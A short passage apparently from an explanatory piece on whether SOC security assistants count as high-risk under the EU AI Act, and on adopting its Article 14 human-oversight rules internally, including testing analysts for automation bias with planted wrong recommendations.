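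Most SOC assistants probably fall outside this provision, because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The closest category is safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count. An assistant could still be high-risk for another reason, for example if its purpose includes monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour, as a tool for detecting malicious insiders might. A SOC with such a tool, or with an assistant that can shut down industrial equipment, needs legal advice.

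A SOC outside the Act's scope could adopt Article 14 as an internal standard, but the older experiments showed that awareness alone does not prevent automation bias. The SOC would also have to plant wrong recommendations and count how many its analysts stop.
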